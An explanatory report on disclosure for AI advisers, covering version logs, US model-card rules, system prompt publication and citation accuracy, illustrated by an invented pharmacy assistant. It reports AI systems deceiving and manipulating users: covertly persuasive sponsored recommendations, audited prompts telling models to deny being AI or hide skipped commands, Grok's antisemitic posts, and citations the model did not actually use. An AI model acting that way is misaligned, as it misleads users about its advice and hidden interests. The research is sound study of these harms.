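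### What a usable record holds

A usable record must identify everything that could have changed the answer. The table shows an example for the imaginary pharmacy assistant, with invented values.

| Field | Example | What it rules in or out later |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | Qwen3-14B, 4-bit, with a checksum of the file | A replaced or recompressed model |
| Settings | Most probable token; maximum reply length; version of the serving software | A changed configuration |
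| Prompt version | Prompt 7, in use since 3 November 2026 | Changed instructions |
| Sources and retrieval date | Product information for both medicines, as retrieved on 12 November 2026 | Reference text that someone has since updated |
| Log reference | A unique number that leads to the full input and output | A misremembered question or answer |

A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. This makes it better evidence than a name typed into a form. When a provider runs the model, the software should store the identifier returned with each answer as well as the one it requested, because the requested name may be an alias that can refer to different versions. OpenAI's interface has returned a dated model name and a "fingerprint" of the server configuration. The fingerprint lets customers detect some changes that don't show up in the model name.

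The pharmacist's screen should show only the log reference and the date, in a form that staff can copy into the patient's notes.

#### An answer disputed three months later

Suppose that on 12 November a pharmacist asks whether a patient on 40 mg of simvastatin may start amlodipine. The assistant replies "Yes" and doesn't mention that simvastatin is limited to 20 mg when taken with amlodipine. The pharmacist dispenses both, and in February the patient complains of muscle damage. The pharmacist remembers that the assistant cleared the combination, but when the assistant's supplier types in the same question, it gets a correct warning.

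If the hospital has stored only the product's name, investigators can't tell whether the pharmacist misremembered the answer or left out the dose, or whether the supplier changed the product in December.

Safety staff can use the log reference to retrieve exactly what the pharmacist typed and read, without needing a working copy of the model. A deployer that can keep only one thing should keep these logs. They contain patient data, so the hospital also has to protect them and decide when to delete them. The AI Act's minimum retention period of six months for high-risk systems would cover this complaint but not one that arrived in June.

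To find out why the assistant was wrong, staff have to rerun the question with the same model file, settings, prompt and reference text. If the error returns, they change one component at a time. If the stored amlodipine text lacked the dose limit and the error disappears when they paste in the current edition, the fault was in the database, and the hospital needs to check every answer that used the old text. If the text included the limit but the model didn't apply it, the hospital needs to check other answers from the same model and prompt.

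A rerun may give a different answer even when the model and prompt are the same. Horace He and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times, with the software set to always pick the most probable token. They got 80 different replies. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size slightly alters how the computer rounds its calculations. This occasionally changes which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the text differs from that point on. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 replies were identical.

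One correct rerun therefore doesn't rule out a fault in the assistant. If the assistant omits the dose limit in 3% of runs, a single rerun will include it 97% of the time. Even a hundred reruns would miss the fault about 5% of the time. The hospital should either use serving software that gives repeatable results or rerun the question many times and report how often the error appears.

All of this is possible because the hospital holds the model file. If a provider hosts the model and has retired the version that gave the advice, the log still shows what the assistant answered, but no one outside the provider can investigate why. Buyers should ask providers to keep old versions available for at least as long as patients normally take to complain.

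### Model cards, and a US rule that put them in front of clinicians

A version record identifies the model but doesn't describe it. The description is usually in a model card, a short document covering what the model is for, what data its developers used, how well it performs for different groups of people, and where it shouldn't be used. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*.

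The United States has run the largest trial of showing such documents to the people who use the advice. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies electronic health-record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In its proposal to cut the certification rules, ONC (2025) cited a 2021 survey in which 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians reported having a certified system, so a condition of certification affects almost every hospital.

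In December 2023 ONC finalised the HTI-1 rule. It required developers of certified software to give users a set of "source attributes" for any predictive tool supplied with the software, such as a sepsis alert or a score for a patient's risk of readmission. Akin Gump's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation* counts 31 attributes in nine categories, up from 14 in the proposal. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2025. The rule would probably have covered a medicines adviser that a vendor built into its certified record system.

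The attributes covered who built the tool, who funded it, its intended use, patients and users, its known risks, its training data, how the developer had validated it and how well it performed. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that ONC itself called these the "AI model card" requirements. Developers also had to describe how they would maintain and update the tool. From that description, a hospital could learn how often to expect a new version, but not which version had produced a given alert.

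The information on the cards had to be in plain language, but HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) shows that a developer could provide it "via direct display, drill down, or link out", so a card could be several clicks away from the alert. Developers only had to make the information available, and could comply fully even if no clinician ever opened it. ONC tried to create some demand with *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), a leaflet from the month before the duty began, which urged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers, "show me the source attributes!"

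#### Why the agency removed it

In December 2025, less than a year after the requirement took effect, ONC proposed dropping it as part of a wider deregulatory rule called HTI-5. Its main reason, quoted in Healthcare Dive (2025), was that there was "no publicly available evidence" that the transparency requirements had improved patient care. ONC said such evidence could include hospitals removing deficient algorithms or testing a tool on their own patients' data. It added that transparency about how an AI application was designed and tested "may not have the savings and benefits we anticipated".

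This is a statement that evidence is missing, not a finding that the cards failed. Eleven months is a short time to buy, test or withdraw hospital software, let alone publish a study of the process. ONC's argument is stronger on cost, since developers had complained about a related requirement to support predictive tools that use any item in the standard patient dataset, down to the type of phone number. It is also reasonable to expect a mandatory disclosure to show some benefit eventually.

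Politics also played a part. When ONC adopted the original rule, it cited two of President Biden's executive orders, on racial equity and on AI safety. President Trump revoked both in January 2025, and ONC mentioned this when explaining its proposed change. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* lists both a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory stance as grounds for the change.

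ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that it removes the requirements to display source attributes, keep them up to date and manage the risks of predictive tools. These changes take effect on 28 December 2026, so the cards are still formally required until then. The $1.55 billion in the headline is ONC's estimate of the savings from the whole rule, most of which is unrelated to AI.

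By then the agency had a more specific reason. ONC had concluded that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a blog about AI in medicine. The post gives no figure for how often they did. Gayed (2026), who welcomed the decision in an investment newsletter, *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, writes more bluntly that developers had been paying engineers "to build a screen nobody read". According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC also argued that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for federal anti-discrimination rules.

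#### Who the readers were

Low use at the bedside is plausible, because a clinician deciding whether to act on a sepsis alert has little need for a description of the training data, and a pharmacist with about a minute for each prescription has even less. But Nonalgorithmic reports that most of the public comments on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Some argued that the main audience had always been the hospital staff who choose AI tools, buy them and monitor their safety, rather than clinicians.

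*Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, from a handbook for academic medical centres, offers some support for that. It makes the source attributes a required item on the checklist for any new clinical AI tool, and treats a vendor that won't supply them as a risk to the hospital. The handbook also calls for the same 31 items for tools that a hospital builds itself, and reports that several large centres adopted the model-card format for this reason. Counting how many clinicians clicked on a card would not measure any of this activity.

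A checklist isn't proof of benefit either, because it shows only that a committee asks for the cards. While the rule was in force, nobody seems to have measured whether committees that read the cards rejected more bad tools. The removal was therefore based on how the wrong readers used the cards, and its opponents had no data on how committees used them.

ONC's decision is harder to defend because it treated another part of the same proposal differently. It had also planned to drop all 13 privacy and security criteria, but kept them after most commenters objected. Gayed reports that small and rural providers argued they have the least bargaining power to get such features written into a contract. The same is true of model cards, since a large academic centre can refuse to buy a tool without one, while a rural hospital will probably take what the vendor offers. Gayed defends the distinction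 on the grounds that buyers can't easily verify security, whereas a vendor's explanation of its own AI can be left to the market. But a hospital can't easily check how a vendor trained and validated a model either, which is why it would want the card.

From 28 December, American hospitals will have to ask for the information if they want it. Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again at every model update. Similarly, Vought's memo still tells federal agencies to request a model, system or data card when they buy a language model. For the pharmacy assistant, the two kinds of document should be linked by putting on each card the identifier of the version it describes, because a validation result for last year's model is weak evidence of how the current one performs.

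### What users infer from a version label

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same AI advice with and without a version label and measured whether the label led them to rely on the advice more appropriately. ONC missed an opportunity with the HTI-1 cards. It could have required some vendors to display the cards beside the alert and others to link to them, then compared what clinicians did.

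The nearest large study, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), concerns developers. It analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and often left out limitations and evaluation results, which a buyer would need most. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse ones or none, and found that adding them was moderately associated with more weekly downloads. This suggests that a card can attract users, but it doesn't show that those users chose better models.

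Users may misread a version label. A pharmacist may assume that a higher version number means better advice on medicines, although the provider may have improved only the model's programming. "Installed 3 November 2026" could suggest that the assistant's medical knowledge is current to that day, when the training data may be a year or more older. These are guesses, but a deployer can easily test them by showing the label to a few dozen staff and asking what they infer from it about the answer. Until someone has done that, a date and log reference in small type are probably safer than a prominent model name.

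## Disclosing the instructions given to the model

A deployer can change an AI adviser's advice by adding a few sentences to the system prompt, without changing the model. Suppose the company supplying the pharmacy assistant also sells medicines. The table shows three hypothetical instructions it might add and how each would appear to someone at the counter.

| Instruction | What the pharmacist reads | What the pharmacist may conclude |
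|---|---|---|
| "If several products are suitable, recommend ours." | A good case for one brand of amlodipine | That brand is the best |
| "Do not mention that the database leaves out herbal medicines." | "No interaction found" for simvastatin and St John's wort, a herbal remedy that weakens it | The assistant checked the pair |
| "Answer directly. Avoid 'may' and 'possibly'." | "Safe at this dose." | The evidence is strong |

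The pharmacist can't trace any of these replies to the prompt, because a model with no such instructions could have written the same words. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, warn that users may mistake the effects of a model's instructions for the model's own character.

### How far instructions can move a decision

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested the first kind of instruction. They had 2,012 American e-book readers each choose a book from a large catalogue, and secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one. When it was told to persuade people to choose them, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of that group reported noticing any bias. When it was also told to hide its intent, 40.7% chose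 a sponsored book, and only 14.6% noticed any bias.

The chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. They also added caveats to the other books far more often, and users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of this one-sided hedging. This is a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics, but it is still worrying for anyone who treats caveats as a sign of honesty.

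Buying a novel risks only a few dollars, and a pharmacist knows more about statins than a reader knows about an unread book. But expertise may not protect people much from an AI's hidden leaning. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, reports an Anthropic study in which experts followed an AI agent's hidden leaning 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Lasser describes that task as fairly low-stakes too.

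Instructions can also bias advice before the model recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulates a shopping assistant whose operator controls only which questions it asks. For example, it might ask about battery life because the sponsored laptop has a good battery, but never ask about weight, which the customer cares about more. The recommendation would follow from the customer's answers and still be wrong, and someone who audited only the recommendations would miss the bias.

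### Grok's prompt changes in July 2025

The best-documented case involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In early July 2025, it began posting antisemitic remarks on the social network X and calling itself "MechaHitler".

Outsiders could look for a cause because xAI was already publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, xAI started publishing them after two unauthorised changes to the prompt, one of which had led to political censorship and the other, in May 2025, to racially charged statements.

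The programmer and blogger Simon Willison suspected two of the published instructions. One allowed politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The other was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and it ended, "No need to repeat this to the user." xAI then edited the prompt repeatedly, as Neumann and colleagues show from the public record:

- On 9 July it deleted the instruction about politically incorrect claims.
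- On 12 July it added a similar one, along with encouragement to make "fair and rational criticisms".
- On 15 July it deleted a passage that permitted vulgarity, and added an instruction to answer from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

Grok was answering political questions under three different sets of instructions on the 8th, the 10th and the 14th, but the product name stayed the same.

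On 12 July xAI blamed the episode on a different passage, which told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out that this passage wasn't in any version of the prompt xAI had published, and recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. Likewise, the pharmacy assistant's log should store the prompt the software sent, not the one in the project folder.

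The last edit dealt with a separate problem. Grok 4, released that same week, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. According to xAI, the model had not been instructed to do this, but had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and so looked up what its maker thought. Users had no way to tell whether a slant in Grok's answers that month came from a published instruction, an unpublished one or the model itself.

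The developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt edit could be the whole explanation, because a small edit doesn't make other companies' models racist. The effect of an instruction depends on the model that receives it. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) added the same sentence, "Always disclose you are AI when asked," to the start of prompts for models from different providers, and it worked more reliably for some than for others. A disclosed prompt is good evidence of what a deployer wanted, but someone has to test the system to find out what it does.

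### An audit of 88 system prompts

*AISPA* (Artificial Intelligence System Prompt Assurance; Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audited the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products, judging their instructions on eight dimensions. The right-hand column paraphrases instructions that the researchers found in real prompts and marked as working against users.

| Dimension | A problematic instruction |
|---|---|
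| Identity transparency | Never admit to being an AI language model |
| Truthfulness | Skip a command that makes no sense, and don't tell the user |
| Privacy | Work personal information into replies without revealing that you have access to it |
| Safety of actions | If a command doesn't produce the expected output, assume it worked |
| User control and manipulation | Steer the conversation somewhere new without being asked |
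| Handling of unsafe requests | Place no limits on dark or violent sexual fiction |
| Harm prevention | Refuse to discuss emotional topics, and offer no support |
| Fairness and neutrality | Consider yourself free to be offensive or unkind |

The auditors scored passages, usually single sentences, and skipped those that only defined what the product does. A passage got +1 on a dimension if it protected users and −1 if it worked against them. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, proposed the passages and scores. Six trained people checked its proposals and added passages it had missed, and three experts made the final decisions. A −1 stood only if all three experts agreed, so the audit probably undercounts problems.

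The paper's headline figure is 3,249 instructions, but the final dataset contains 2,420 scores for 1,818 passages, some of which were scored on several dimensions. Only 74 of the scores are negative, spread over 34 of the 88 products (38.6%, which the paper rounds to 40%). All but one product had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 (23.9%) had one on every dimension, and 14 of those 21 were general-purpose chatbots.

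Problems with user control were the most common, affecting 18.2% of products. Many involved instructions telling coding tools and autonomous agents to act without asking for confirmation. Problems with truthfulness came next, at 14.8%. The share of products with a problematic instruction fell from 67% among those from the first quarter of 2025 to 29% among those from the last. The experts also set aside 29 borderline passages, such as "Never end or suggest ending the conversation."

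Lin and colleagues took the prompts from six GitHub collections of leaked or publicly disclosed texts rather than through official channels, so 38.6% is not an estimate for AI products in general. Companies that guard their prompts well are probably under-represented, and nobody knows whether their prompts are better or worse. Some of the texts may also have been out of date or incomplete. The researchers found a second version of 50 of the 88 prompts in another collection, but only 22 of those pairs overlapped by more than 70%. They attribute the differences mainly to updates and to whether a collection included descriptions of the model's tools.

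The sample includes 37 general chatbots and 25 coding assistants but no dedicated medical, legal or financial adviser, so a hospital will find the method more useful than the percentages. The hospital should add a dimension for commercial conflicts of interest, since none of the eight specifically covers them. It also shouldn't rank products by total score, because one instruction to conceal a gap in the drug database matters more than many reminders to be polite. A low count of protective instructions can also be misleading, since a developer may have trained the same behaviour into the model.

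### What users want to see, and whether they would understand it

Neumann and colleagues explained system prompts to 109 English-speaking users, showed them real examples and asked what they wanted to know. Of these users, 89% wanted some transparency, 68% definitely and 21% depending on the situation. Some of those who said it depended mentioned medical, legal or financial advice. The full text of the prompt was the most popular format, with 27% of choices, ahead of a summary of the whole prompt, with 23%. People tended to prefer the full text in a settings menu and a summary at the start of a new chat.

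Most participants also accepted some arguments against making prompts public, with 73% agreeing that the security risks were real and 57% agreeing that people might misuse the information. They gave less weight to the companies' own interests. One participant wrote that transparency might be a problem for the AI company, "but that is no concern of mine".

The survey measures what people say they want, and their answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Few end-users in Smith and colleagues' survey chose the system prompt when they could pick only three disclosures. People who have just learned what a system prompt is may well want to see one but still prefer sources and an explanation when they need an answer.

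Neither survey tested whether people can predict what a model will do from reading its prompt. The closest study, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), asked 80 Americans to write a system prompt for an emotional support chatbot and then predict how strongly the chatbot would show various traits. Their predictions went in the right direction but were significantly off for 11 of 15 traits. They expected the chatbot to be more honest and factual, and less sycophantic, than the measurements indicated.

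Half of the participants also saw a chart of the traits their prompt was likely to produce. They trusted the chatbot more than the other group did (5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale), but were no more confident about predicting unintended behaviour and didn't design their chatbots differently. A deployer that displayed such a chart beside its advice might gain users' trust without helping them use the advice better.

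The result may not carry over to disclosed prompts, because participants wrote their own prompts rather than reading someone else's. The study also measured the "actual" traits from a small model's internal activity, not from what the chatbot said. No published study appears to have shown users the real prompt of an AI adviser and checked whether they could predict its answers. A hospital could show a dozen pharmacists its assistant's prompt, ask them to predict, for instance, whether the assistant will ever recommend a rival's brand, and compare their predictions with its replies.

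### What companies publish

The Future of Life Institute reviewed eight companies in November 2025 and found that two published the system prompts of their main products.

| Company | Published | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024, with a log of changes | Tool descriptions; anything for customers who use the programming interface |
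| xAI | Prompts for Grok on its own site and on X, and text it adds for some customers of the programming interface | At least one passage in use in July 2025 |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | Nothing for their leading systems | The whole prompt |

In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. That claim conflicts with the institute's finding on xAI, so a buyer interested in Grok should check when xAI last updated the public copy of its prompts. Some companies also publish prompts for particular tools. In December 2025 the French developer Mistral included the prompts for its coding assistant, Vibe, in the program's open-source code.

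Even Anthropic's publication has gaps that affect advice. It omits tool descriptions, which list the tools a model can use, such as web search or a drug database, and specify when to use them. These descriptions can determine whether the model looks up a dose limit or answers from memory, so a reader who sees only the main prompt may wrongly assume the assistant always checks.

No provider publishes the prompts its customers write, which is a bigger gap. Someone who consults a bank's assistant built on Claude learns nothing about the bank's instructions from Anthropic's website. The bank itself may not know all the instructions its assistant receives. In August 2025 Willison found signs that OpenAI was adding hidden instructions to GPT-5 for API customers, and that these stayed in force when a customer supplied a prompt. As a customer, he wanted OpenAI to officially document everything that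 went into the model.

Authorities and large buyers can get more information about a model's instructions. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must include the system prompt in the report they prepare on each model. US agencies can request prompts under memorandum M-26-04.

### The case for secrecy

Companies have several reasons to keep prompts private. Publishing a prompt shows people the safeguards and their wording, which makes the safeguards easier to bypass. It also gives competitors the result of months of testing. Some prompts run to tens of thousands of characters, which few users would read. Political opponents can also quote single sentences out of context.

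The security argument is weakened by the number of prompts already in circulation. Neumann and colleagues assembled 1,309, most of them from public collections. Secrecy therefore does more to keep prompts from ordinary users than from determined attackers. Anthropic has also published its chat prompts for more than two years, which suggests that at least one large provider finds the risk tolerable. If a safeguard fails as soon as somebody reads it, the deployer should move it out of the prompt and into software that limits what the model can access.

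Trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold a prompt's exact wording from the public, but an auditor can still read it under a confidentiality agreement. None of these reasons justifies hiding a commercial interest. Disclosing that a pharmacy assistant favours its supplier's brand gives the pharmacist a reason to compare products and does not help an attacker.

In American law, an agent owes loyalty to the person they act for. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that secret instructions from the company behind an AI agent can conflict with that duty. In its example, an AI agent buys from the more expensive of two sellers because its maker has a deal with that seller. The user still pays less than their stated maximum, but doesn't get the best price.

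### Choosing between four kinds of disclosure

| Option | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Outsiders can compare versions and spot harmful changes | Exposes safeguards and know-how; most users won't read it |
| Plain summary | Short enough to read before use | The deployer decides what to leave out, and must rewrite it after each change |
| Review by an outside auditor | Covers the whole prompt in confidence, and can include tests of behaviour | Fees and delay; users have to trust the auditor |
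| Statement of conflicts of interest | Tells users about the instructions most likely to work against them | Commercially awkward; users may ignore it |

Lin and colleagues propose that developers submit prompts to an auditor for confidential review before release, and that the public be able to see which products passed. This is difficult because prompts can change quickly. xAI edited one prompt three times in a week, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT's over a weekend to contain GPT-4o's sycophancy. Each certificate should therefore name the exact prompt version it covers. The deployer could rerun the auditor's tests after each later edit and keep the log that Neumann and colleagues recommend, which records what changed, when, why and who authorised it.

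A statement of conflicts is the easiest option, but its wording matters. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, which was not significantly fewer than the 61.2% without the warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr got a much larger effect by showing people the chatbot's instructions. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but Salvi and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: their label identified the product but didn't reveal that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion. A better statement for the pharmacy might be, "This assistant has instructions to recommend its supplier's products and to say less about others."

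Participants in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a design study of notices about manipulative chatbots, found information easier to understand in layers than all at once, and they engaged less when a disclosure took more effort to reach. The designers settled on one compulsory notice with optional further detail. The notice appeared only after users had time to read the message it referred to.

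A warned user also needs a way to act on the warning. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that adding a request of about thirty tokens to the user's question removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models it tested, except when the sponsored products were themselves harmful. A button marked "Compare all suitable products" could make that request for the pharmacist, even if the pharmacist did not suspect anything.

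For most deployers, it is sensible to show a conflict-of-interest statement on the screen, put a summary one click away, and give the full prompt to safety staff and an auditor. A hospital can go further and forbid the supplier's sales instruction in its contract. Salvi and colleagues suggest a similar way of separating recommendations from commercial aims, which, on their evidence, would protect users better than a label.

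## Showing where the claims in the advice come from

Of the five disclosures, only sources let a pharmacist check an answer against something the model didn't write. End-users in Smith and colleagues' survey also valued sources highly for a health question. But a link beside a sentence can mean different things depending on how the software attached it.

### How an adviser attaches sources

The pharmacy assistant fetches documents before it writes, so its software can show an accurate list of them. But the list doesn't show which document supports which claim, so a pharmacist checking one dose limit may have to search all of them.

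A model can also cite passages as it writes, by ending each sentence with a marker that points to one of the fetched passages. The pharmacist can then see where to check each claim. However, the model generates the markers too, so a marker can point to the wrong passage.

Other systems write the answer first and search for support afterwards. Google's Gemini once worked this way, according to *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*. Its answers came without sources, but users could request a double-check, which highlighted passages in green if Google Search had found similar content and linked to that content. The linked page was not necessarily the one Gemini had used.

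A search of this kind can produce a correct citation to a source that the model did not use. Suppose a model learned during training that the simvastatin limit with amlodipine is 20 mg. It writes that figure from memory, and the software then finds and cites UK guidance that agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such citations unfaithful by design.

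### Two measures on a five-sentence answer

Auditors mostly use two measures. Citation recall is the share of claims in an answer that their citations support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany.

In this invented example, a pharmacist asks about a patient who takes simvastatin and needs clarithromycin.

| Sentence in the answer | Source cited | Does the source support it? |
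|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop simvastatin while the patient takes clarithromycin. | NHS guidance | Yes |
| | Clarithromycin product information | Yes |
| 2. Clarithromycin blocks the enzyme that clears simvastatin. | Clarithromycin product information | Yes |
| 3. The combination can cause muscle damage, which is sometimes fatal. | Simvastatin leaflet | No: it mentions the damage but not the deaths |
| 4. Restart simvastatin when the course ends. | NHS guidance | Yes |
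| 5. If the patient also takes amlodipine, restart at 40 mg. | None | No source to check |

Three of the five sentences (1, 2 and 4) have support, so recall is 60%. Four of the five citations support their sentence, so precision is 80%.

The last sentence is the dangerous one, because the limit with amlodipine is 20 mg. Yet it lowers recall no more than a harmless uncited remark would, and it doesn't affect precision. A supplier could also raise precision to 100% by deleting the leaflet citation, but the answer would be no better and recall would still be 60%. A buyer should therefore ask for both figures and a list of the uncited claims.

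Both figures depend on how the auditor counts. Sentence 3 makes two claims, and an auditor who counts them separately will find support for four of the six claims, or 67%. An auditor who accepts partial support will report 80% recall and 100% precision for the same text. Some audits instead report the share of answers in which every claim has support, which is a much stricter standard. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of support, only about 60% of ten-claim answers would meet it.

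### Whether the model used the source it cites

An answer can score 100% on both measures even if the model ignored every document it cited. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and influenced it. The last condition is hard to check because faithful and unfaithful citations look the same on the screen.

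They tested for one symptom, a model citing a passage just because its words match. They gave real users' questions, each with five Wikipedia passages, to Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents. They then took a short phrase for which the model had cited one passage, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted it onto the end of a different passage, and asked again. The pasted phrase carried almost no information, so if the model cited the altered passage for it, the model was probably just matching words.

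When the model repeated its earlier statement, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if that passage was random, 57% if the model had previously judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

The paper's abstract overstates this result by describing it as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. The 57% measures how often a planted phrase led the model to add a citation, and nobody knows what share of the model's ordinary citations had the same cause. The experiment also covered only one model, now more than two years old. Still, the experiment does show that even a model trained to cite its sources can cite one because its words match the claim.

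A hospital can test its own assistant more directly. Wallat and colleagues suggest that if someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, a faithful system should change its answer or rely on different evidence. Staff could change the simvastatin limit from 20 mg to 10 mg in a test copy of the database and ask the question again. If the assistant answers 10 mg, or points out that the figure looks wrong, it used the document. If it still answers 20 mg and cites the altered page, the figure came from the model's memory.

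That second assistant would show no errors in daily use, because 20 mg is correct. But when the official limit changed and the hospital updated its database, the assistant would still recommend the old dose, with a link to the new page.

### What audits have found

The largest recent medical audit covers Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many search results. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and received an overview for 96.4% of them. A program checked each statement that had a citation against the pages cited for it. After correcting for the program's errors, the researchers estimated that the pages supported 56.7% of these statements. Of all statements in the overviews, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation. One overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the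 head, but none of the cited pages contained that advice.

Overviews were most likely to lack sources on high-risk questions, where 17.6% had none, compared with 6.4% on low-risk questions. The questions came from a benchmark and averaged 44 words, so the rates may differ for ordinary searches.

The audit also used GPT-4.1 to grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Overviews that stuck more closely to their sources were no more accurate. A hospital therefore can't treat a good citation score as evidence that the advice is right, and has to test accuracy separately.

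A claim without a citation may still have come from a source. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected chat logs donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran 1,000 of the users' prompts through newer models. They split the answers into claims and used AI judges to compare each claim with the pages the model had retrieved. The citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30–46% of cases. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims matched only pages that the model had retrieved but never cited.

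At least 15–20% of claims matched no source. In ChatGPT's answers, these claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation beside them. A pharmacist can't tell an unsupported claim from one whose source the model didn't cite, but an auditor with the retrieval logs can.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter kind of citation in *Verifiable by Construction*. They asked 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines, and told the models to follow each claim with a word-for-word quote. Software can check that a quote is genuine, and a busy clinician can read it without opening the source. Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotes to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5 mini had the highest share of fully supported claims, at 78.3%.

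Most of Opus 5's quotes were relevant but left out part of the claim, such as a number or a condition. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the share of its claims with full support rose to 85.1%. A deployer could add this second search to make answers easier to check. But like the first, it would look for support after the answer was written, so it wouldn't show where the claims came from.

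A citation's link can work and lead to a relevant page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with citations. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A long list of sources may therefore be a reason to check the claims more carefully.

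Invented sources are now rare in answers based on a web search. Amani and colleagues found that 1–2% of cited web addresses were hallucinated. Bibliographic references are less reliable. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, only 49.34% of the references ChatGPT-5 gave for orthopaedic guidelines matched the medical database PubMed in every detail. A small typing error lowers that figure as much as a serious error does, but the figure also doesn't measure whether the publications support the advice.

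Two studies from 2025 found that AI tools often make sourcing errors when answering questions about news. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found serious sourcing problems in 31% of them. Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of the others, and EBU (2025) attributes this largely to poor sourcing. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked them to identify the originals. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools got more than 60% wrong.

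The medical results also fit those of SourceCheckup, a 2025 audit of the web sources that models cite for medical questions. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found that half or more of a model's responses lacked full support from the sources they cited.

Percentages from different audits are not a sound basis for ranking products. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes one benchmark in which research agents' citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. A buyer comparing two advisers has to put the same questions to both and apply the same counting rules.

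### How often users open the sources

People rarely open the sources cited in AI search summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults. They clicked a cited source in 1% of their visits to search pages with an AI summary, and an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

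Summaries may appear mainly on questions that need less reading anyway. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, controlling for query length, query type and differences between individuals. The gap in clicks on search results remained, though browsing records can't prove that the summaries caused it. The 1% figure may be slightly low, because the researchers recorded only the first three sources of each summary and collected the summaries some weeks after the searches.

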